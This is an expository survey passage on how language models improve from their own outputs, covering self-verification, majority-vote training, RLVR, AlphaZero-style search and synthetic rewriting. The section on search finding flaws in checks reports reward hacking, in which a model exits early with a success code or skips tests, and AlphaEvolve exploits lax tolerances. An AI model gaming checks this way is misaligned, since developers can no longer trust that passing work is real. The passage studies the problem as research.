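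"Mind the Gap" (Song et al., 2024) measures how much a model's accuracy improves when its answers are filtered or reweighted using its own judgments, an improvement it calls the generation-verification gap. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. Some prompts asked for "correct" or "incorrect", some for written reasoning followed by a score, and others for a choice between two answers. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models showed little or no gap with most methods. When models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap, which measures improvement as a share of the room left for it, grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap did not grow steadily, because larger models make fewer mistakes and those are harder to detect. When one model judged another's answers, the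 gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator.

The largest models in the study had about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend only suggests that today's models have larger relative gaps. The trend also does not hold on every task. The table gives results for the Qwen-2 family on trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
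|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it, so a model's written judgment may miss the same facts that its answers miss. Gekhman and colleagues found that models hold facts they never state. Both findings can hold because Gekhman's team read those facts from internal activations with a classifier trained on labelled questions, while Song and colleagues asked the models for a verdict.

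A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reason well enough to check a grid, and had probably been trained on far more examples of checked mathematics than of checked sudoku.

### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted answers to GSM8K problems and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With the simple "correct" or "incorrect" judgments, it nearly disappeared after one round.

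Repeated filtering soon stops helping if the filter's errors are systematic. The only wrong answers left are the ones the filter always accepts, as with the biased verifier in the previous section.

Part of the measured improvement came from models learning to write answers in the format that the benchmark expected, rather than from judging. As a result, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round of training than their gap could explain.

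The models also lost variety. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, probably because the models rejected rare correct answers. Such losses are hard to reverse. Liu points out in *Model Collapse Despite Ground-Truth Verification* that even an exact proof checker, which can certify the proofs it receives, cannot restore kinds of proof that the generator no longer writes.

Combining several judging methods gives a modest improvement. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three methods each had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points. The methods' scores were only weakly correlated, so one often caught mistakes that another missed.

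### Majority votes

A model can also judge its answers without reading them, by counting how often each one appears. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sampled answer is right with probability 60%, independently of the others. A vote of nine is right if at least five are right:

Σ_(k=5 to 9) C(9,k)·0.6^k·0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 27% of the time and does worse than a single answer.

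| Answers in the vote | Vote right, if each answer is right 60% of the time | Vote right, if each answer is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 99 | 98% | 2% |

Whether voting among a model's answers improves accuracy depends on how often the model gets each individual question right. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has an accuracy of 60%, but voting cannot improve it. On open-ended questions, the right answer can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many different answers.

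Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a two-way vote into two parts. Let B be 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a sample of m answers produces a different majority from the model's true preference. The chance of a wrong vote is then

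B + (1 − 2B)·V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where ρ is the chance that a single answer is right. More votes shrink V but leave B unchanged. A large, stable majority for a wrong answer looks just like one for a right answer, so without outside supervision there is generally no way to tell which questions have B = 1.

### Training on majority answers

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the training label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. The method is called "test-time" because the model can train on the very questions it has to answer, since no answer key is needed.

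He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a team that includes the method's lead inventor, show that this too is sharpening. If the majority answer has probability p, a complete update with penalty β raises it to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% moves to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

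Training a model on its own majority answers can raise accuracy while destroying variety. Suppose a test consists of two-choice questions, and the model answers correctly 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. Before training, nine attempts at each question would include the right answer for 99.7% of the questions, about the same as random guessing, but afterwards they would do so for only 70%.

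Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six benchmarks, testing each model on the questions it had trained on. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks, MATH-500 and the mathematics part of the exam collection MMLU-Pro.

| Model | MATH-500, before and after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before and after |
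|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

Wrong majorities do not explain all of these failures. Wang and colleagues' variant updates more cautiously when the vote is close and is designed to preserve answers that were once unanimous. It has no more access to correct answers than TTRL does, yet it raised the MMLU-Pro scores of all five models. Two of them still collapsed on another benchmark.

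*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. The paper also describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Its remedy gives extra weight to answers that an external tool has verified, so the reward no longer depends only on the model's own votes.

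R-Zero extends the method by generating the questions as well. One model earns a reward for writing problems on which a second model, the solver, is about 50% confident, and the solver trains on its own majority answers. These problems leave plenty of room for sharpening, but their majority labels are also the least reliable, and are effectively random when the solver is split evenly between two possible answers.

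He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, training on majority labels matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often while its accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, but did not prevent it. Other rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low average entropy encouraged repetition.

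To see what happens to individual questions, the researchers trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model's confidence in it grew. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model only locally. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy on other competition problems still rose. Those labels can't have taught the model anything correct about mathematics. He and colleagues suggest that sharpening carried over to problems where the model's most common answer was right, though better formatting could also have contributed,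 as it did in Song and colleagues' work.

Self-judgment worked better in the number game Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target and can check a proposed expression by doing the arithmetic. The same Qwen model and a larger one kept improving without collapse when trained on their own verdicts. He and colleagues count this as an external reward, but it does not meet the stricter definition of an outside signal because the model itself does the checking. The rules of arithmetic already determine which expressions are right, so the check adds only computation.

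### Self-rewarding models and a drifting judge

Essays and advice have no single answer to count, so the model has to assess quality. In the self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and good judging. In each later round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same loop to individual steps of reasoning. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, replaces the written score with the model's log-probability for each answer, which turns the loop into repeated sharpening.

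Song and colleagues note that self-rewarding models level off after about as many rounds as their own models did. Their measurements suggest one reason. When they asked models for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, so the scores did little to distinguish between answers. Plateaus can also have causes other than a shortage of information. *EvoCoT* (2025) gives models the correct answers to problems and has them write the reasoning, but they still stop improving. The average score of one small model rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and did not improve in the third, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9.

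*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared different ways of choosing the pairs used to train a model with DPO. Accuracy rose by 7.7% with a strong judge and by 1.5% when the model was its own judge, and barely changed with random scores. Self-judging left the model well below its starting point under a training method that uses the full ranking of answers instead of only the best and worst. On GSM8K, the model's ranking correlated slightly negatively with the strong judge's (−0.2), so using more of the ranking also meant learning more of its errors.

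All these judges began with some ability to tell good answers from bad, but one lost it as Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It judged, for example, whether a reply was concise enough or followed the requested format, and its standards drifted until it rejected nearly everything. Each round produced plausible criticisms, so nobody reading a single round would have noticed the problem. Once a judge gives the same verdict on every reply, its verdicts carry no information. The closed-loop bound allows this loss but does not predict whether a judge will drift toward rejecting everything or toward accepting everything, which would be just as useless.

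### A proof that self-verification prevents collapse

Despite these failures, there is theoretical support for letting a model filter its own output. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that errors grow exponentially over successive generations unless training includes enough real data. They then show that a model can avoid this growth by filtering its output according to its own confidence, even if all the training data are synthetic.

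The proof is consistent with the information limit, because preventing collapse only requires the model to keep what it has. How it can do so depends on which model supplies the confidence scores. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports that Fu and colleagues use the fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each prompt. A fixed base model, like the frozen judge described earlier, can restore what later generations lose, whereas if the judge is always the latest model, anything that one generation loses is gone for good.

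In the regression model of *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeated filtering pulls the student towards the verifier's estimate. If the verifier is the original model, the student is pulled back to its starting point, including the original errors. A fixed judge can therefore make the process stable without making the model more accurate.

A model's confidence also has to indicate which of its answers are right, and how well it does so varies. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod asked models to check their own answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the verdicts with simple measures of probability. How useful the verdicts were depended sharply on the task and the model.

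Sumit and colleagues tested a simpler confidence filter whose judge was not fixed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Without a filter, its accuracy on a separate exam stayed near 57%, but it became overconfident, and its accuracy on the 20% of questions it was most confident about fell from 87% to 80%. Most of the change came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from truncated sampling. In a single run without either, the entropy of the model's output stayed flat, as expected, because the gradient for exact samples averages to zero.

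They then kept only the half of the answers in which the current model was most confident. After five rounds, its average confidence was 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when they kept a random half. This was only one run, and it does not refute the theorem, because the judge changed between rounds and each question had only one answer. The filter could therefore only favour easier questions, whereas Fu and colleagues' filter chooses between answers to the same question.

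## Search, self-play and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A model that judges its own answers can make its already likely answers more common, but it seldom reaches an answer that it almost never writes. Search can find such answers because a program tries many candidates, or builds one step by step, and keeps what passes a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If developers then train the model on what the search found, the next search starts with a better model.

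### Turning a rare success into a common one

Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. A single attempt at the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If a program can check after each step whether the partial solution is correct so far, the model needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total.

Few tasks come with a check that shows whether each step leads toward a solution. A proof checker, for example, rejects illegal steps but does not show whether a legal step leads to a proof. Search programs therefore estimate how promising a partial solution is, often using a trained network.

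Now suppose developers train the model on the solutions it found, and its success rate per step rises to 50%. An unaided attempt at a similar ten-step problem then succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so 1,000 complete answers have a 62% chance of including a correct one. The guided search needs two tries per step on average, so the old budget of 100 tries now covers a 50-step problem on average. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this loop expert iteration. A slow search produces good moves, a fast network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search.

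### AlphaZero's loop

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes its training loop, which has four steps.

1. *Policy.* A network takes a position s and returns a probability p_a for each move a, along with a value v that predicts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless.
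2. *Tree search.* Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. At every position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c·p_a·√N(s)/(1 + N(s,a)). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.
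3. *Game result.* The program chooses its move according to the visit counts and continues until the game ends, with the same network playing both sides. The rules then give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. *Retraining.* The optimisation algorithm lowers (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a, where π_a is the share of simulations that went to move a. The first term teaches the network to predict results, and the second teaches it to pick the moves that the search preferred. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.)

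For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search looks ahead, finds that the first move loses a piece, and ends up visiting the moves 100, 660 and 40 times. The training target is therefore 12.5%, 82.5% and 5%. After training on it, the network favors the second move in similar positions, so the search can spend its simulations on what follows that move.

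AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go, shows how much search adds to a given network. Its network was rated 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

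Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show a flaw in the standard measures of information. AlphaZero used no human data, only the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. The resulting network is large and plays better than any person, but by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing.

Strictly, the rules are the only outside signal, because the random starting network contains nothing about chess. The rules and the moves already determine each game's result, so a learner with unlimited computing power would gain no information from it. The network still learns from the results because it can't reliably predict how a game will end. Each result carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so 44 million games provide up to 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. The rest comes from computation. Running 800 simulations for every move of every game turned the consequences of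 the rules into a form the network could learn.

Game results also give the value estimates a fixed standard. The rules decide who wins even when the network misjudges a position, so the standard cannot drift as a self-trained judge's can. The two sides are equally strong, so neither wins every game and the results stay informative.

### Reasoning and proof

Some language tasks have an answer key, though they lack rules that can score every answer. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used an answer key in *STaR*, short for "self-taught reasoner". They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer, asked for reasoning that would lead there, and kept the reasoning that did. Then they fine-tuned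 the original model on all the reasoning they had kept and repeated the process with the new model.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, they got these results.

| Training of GPT-J | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the right answers alone, without reasoning | 60.0% |
| STaR without revealed answers | 68.8% |
| STaR with revealed answers | 72.5% |

An answer key for five-choice questions holds at most 2.3 bits per question, and the first and last rows used the same key. Apart from the few worked examples, the extra 12.5 points therefore came from reasoning the model generated itself. Some bad reasoning also got into the training data, because the key checks only the answer and a random guess is right one time in five.

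*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which was trained without human-written problems or proofs. A program drew random points, lines and circles, and a symbolic engine deduced everything it could about them. For each deduced fact, the program traced back through the deductions to find the ones needed to prove it. Sometimes the proof used an object that the fact itself did not mention. For example, adding the midpoint of the base helps prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. The program moved such objects from the problem into the proof, so that a model trained on these proofs would have to learn to invent them.

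This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed an added object. Forward deduction is routine but guessing which object to add is hard, so the dataset has the asymmetry that Finzi and colleagues look for in useful synthetic data. A language model with only 151 million parameters, trained from scratch on this dataset, proposed objects for the deduction engine to use. On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's proposals. The best earlier method had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

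AlphaProof extended AlphaZero's loop to other areas of mathematics. It replaced the game's rules with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) reports that a model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on what it found. Mistranslated statements were still usable for training because Lean could check proofs of them too.

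On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while solving, by generating many variations of the problem and learning from the ones it could prove before returning to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a second version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

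### Checkable rewards for general language models

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the signals that developers now use as rewards for reasoning, including correct answers, test pass rates, valid proofs and simulator scores. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made this approach widely known. Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and for following the required format.

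The update compares several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This method uses no search tree and doesn't estimate how promising each step is. The model can still search within a single answer by trying an approach, reaching a contradiction and starting again. R1-Zero's answers got much longer during training, and its first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

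DeepSeek then turned the output of reinforcement learning into ordinary training data. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on both sets before a last round of reinforcement learning. Smaller models trained on the same 800,000 examples also improved. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% on the AIME this way, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

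All these systems except AlphaGeometry started from problems that people had written. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent the tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits several examples. A code executor runs each proposed program to check that it works and always gives the same result, and later checks the model's solution. The model is also rewarded for the tasks it invents. The reward is 1 minus the model's success rate on the task, or 0 if it always or never solves it. A task it solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875.

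R-Zero, described earlier, also trains on problems that a model invents, but it takes its labels from majority votes, which are least reliable on those problems. The executor's labels stay correct however hard the task is. Starting from a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero raised the average score by 5.0 points on coding benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics, though none of its tasks were mathematics problems. The executor mostly adds computation, since the model's pretraining data already included a great deal of Python, and it provides no information about which programs are worth understanding.

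### Does RLVR create abilities?

R1-Zero's score suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously from interaction with the training environment. Alternatively, the pretrained model may already have been able to solve most of these problems, but only occasionally.

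*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training. Out of 100 problems, a model might initially solve 50 in half of its attempts, 30 in 2% of its attempts, and 20 in none. Training could change these rates in several ways.

- *Narrower:* the first 50 rise to 90%, and ten of the 30 harder ones rise to 50%, but the other 20 of those drop to zero.
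- *More reliable:* the first 50 rise to 90% and the 30 harder ones to 10%, while the last 20 stay at zero.
- *Wider:* the first 50 rise to 90%, the 30 harder ones to 20%, and ten of the 20 that the model never solved to 10%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 58% | 80% |
| Narrower | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| More reliable | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Wider | 52% | 87% | 90% |

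The first-try scores of the three trained models are almost the same. Only many attempts per problem can separate them.

Yue and colleagues found the "narrower" pattern. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models led at small k, but the originals overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. During training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell.

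With that many attempts, a model could reach a right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the original model's correct solutions were often long and showed it reconsidering its own steps, so it could do this without reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar for code, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full test suite.

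By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, produced models that could solve problems the original could not solve even at large k. This fits the accounting, because a teacher's text can contain methods that the student lacks. DeepSeek's two results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model are consistent with this.

RLVR may stay inside this boundary for two reasons. First, like filtering, it teaches the model nothing about a problem when all 16 attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of the problem's appearances. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, they all fail in 99.8% of appearances. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning produce no signal. Second,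 training concentrates probability on solutions that already work, and some rare ones disappear.

That paper nevertheless argues that a suitable curriculum can move the boundary. For example, suppose a problem needs two skills that the model applies correctly 1% of the time each. The model then solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts and hardly ever gets a reward. If training on easier problems first raises each skill to 50%, the success rate becomes 25%, and ordinary RLVR can continue the training.

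Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) responded to the pessimistic results by training for longer. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep its output varied. The trained model succeeded almost every time on some tasks that the original model never solved, however many times they sampled it. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, especially in logic puzzles. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the original was already strong, pass@128 stayed level or fell. So training can widen the range of problems a model can solve in some areas and narrow it in others.

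Results also depend on the model. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the early evidence about RLVR comes from Qwen models on mathematics, where even random rewards can bring out existing ability.

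Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts (its pass@256), so a test of that size would usually miss the ability. But with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues concede. AlphaZero clearly learned something, even though its untrained network gave every legal move some probability and so could already have produced any game it later played. The question of whether an ability is new therefore only makes sense for a realistic number of attempts, and Yue and colleagues chose 128 to 1,024 for that reason.

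By that standard, the short training runs they studied mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and ProRL added some new ones. Neither team tested models close to the strongest of 2026, where the balance between these two effects could be quite different. Even when training only makes a model more reliable, it can let a search find solutions it would otherwise miss. In the ten-step example, the model could already do every step, but the whole solution was out of reach until training made each step more reliable.

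### A proof that nobody had

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture states, roughly, that waves can focus sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof covers all dimensions and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

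No training text contained this proof, because nobody had found it in 35 years. It already followed from the axioms of mathematics, so the search added computation, as AlphaZero did to the rules of chess.

Lean played a different part here than in AlphaProof, because the full formal check came after the discovery. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version the next day. The order was the same for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and the Lean version took another 17.

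Not every discovery needs a purpose-built search program. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about points at equal distances with a general-purpose model that had no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation for a large collection of results released on 6 October was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful chatbot service.

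Finding a proof doesn't change the model that found it. In Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve, for example, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best programs go into a database used to build the next prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. The database held what the system had learned, while the models' parameters stayed the same throughout. Novikov and colleagues (2025) mentioned training later models on such results only as a possible next step.

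AlphaZero, STaR, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 trained on their own discoveries, and their developers have published how. There is much less public information about training on the 2026 proofs. In its October announcement, OpenAI covered computing costs, summaries of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted, but did not say whether it trains later models on the proofs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called a later set of manuscripts "raw research data". Because the proofs are public, other developers could also train on them.

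In one case, it is also unclear what information went into the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on Navier–Stokes with a colleague for almost a year, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the result came from computation alone, though this doesn't show that the drafts played any part.

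People and models can also build on search results by reading them, without any retraining. OpenAI's October results included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one through conversations with an OpenAI model, and others used AI to shorten it further. A version by the undergraduate Kevin Barreto is three pages long.

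### More search finds more flaws in the check

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 exploits a bug in a test program. The chance of at least one exploit is 0.1% in 100 attempts, about 10% in 10,000, and above 99.99% in a million. If the exploit scores higher than any legitimate solution, a search that keeps the best candidate will return the exploit once it appears.

Difficult problems make this worse. The table assumes that one attempt in 1,000 exploits a bug, whatever the problem.

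| Honest success rate | Share of passing attempts that exploit the bug |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

A test suite that works well on easy exercises can therefore reward mostly exploits on problems at the limit of a model's ability, where developers most want to use search. Reinforcement learning then makes the exploits more frequent, so the next round starts with an exploit rate well above one in 1,000.

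*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. The model learned to end the program with a success code before the tests could run, and to raise an error that made the test software skip them. Each trick worked on almost any task. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn such tricks readily because training converges on whichever part of the signal takes the least information to learn. A command that skips the tests is one short pattern that earns the reward across tasks, whereas correct programs differ from task to task.

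Search without training has the same weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found it very good at exploiting the checking code, for instance by producing degenerate solutions or taking advantage of tolerances that were too generous. Learned judges can be exploited in even more ways. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero with simple rules because it had found that models learned to exploit neural reward models in large training runs.

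A fixed evaluator can still be exploited. Li and colleagues point to a system at Anthropic in which one agent proposes solutions and a fixed evaluator judges them. The evaluator cannot drift, but its bugs also remain, and a long search can find them. Developers can look for exploits with a second check that the search cannot query, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did. This check becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between models, because the choice passes on information about what the check accepts.

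Lean is much harder to fool than a test suite, but it checks only the statement it receives. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is identical to it in the finer sense that calculus requires. As GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is all the disproof needs. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the theorem Lean checked does not cover. A training pipeline that rewarded the whole paper because Lean accepted one theorem would also reward the unchecked parts.

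## Rewriting and recombining source documents

Some facts, such as what happens in a particular novel, can't be worked out by search or computation. They have to come from a source document, which is the outside signal. If the generator knew nothing about the subject beforehand, a reader learns no more from its rewrite than from the original.

Yet student models often learn far more from rewritten versions than from the original. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, note that a language model must be trained on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. A model trained on "A is B" also often fails on questions that start from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

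Suppose a book says on page 3 that Anna taught Boris and on page 90 that Boris designed a bridge. A student model that trains on the book ten times gets the same two sentences each time. A generator with the whole book in its prompt can also write that Boris was Anna's pupil, and that the designer of the bridge studied under Anna. The last statement follows from the book but does not appear in any single sentence. Rewriting therefore combines an outside signal, the book, with computation that makes existing information easier to use.

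### EntiGraph, step by step

Yang and colleagues wanted to teach the contents of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens in all) to Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps.

1. *Extract entities.* GPT-4 reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts.
2. *Write about relations.* A program picks two or three of these entities. GPT-4, again with the full document in its prompt, writes about how they are related in that document.

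The variety comes from the number of entity combinations, so it does not depend on a high sampling temperature. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each can be the subject of a different text. The procedure turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama on this text and some ordinary pretraining data, and tested the model on 4,609 four-choice questions about the books.

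| Model | Access to the books while answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the books themselves | None | Below 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the EntiGraph text | None | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.4% |
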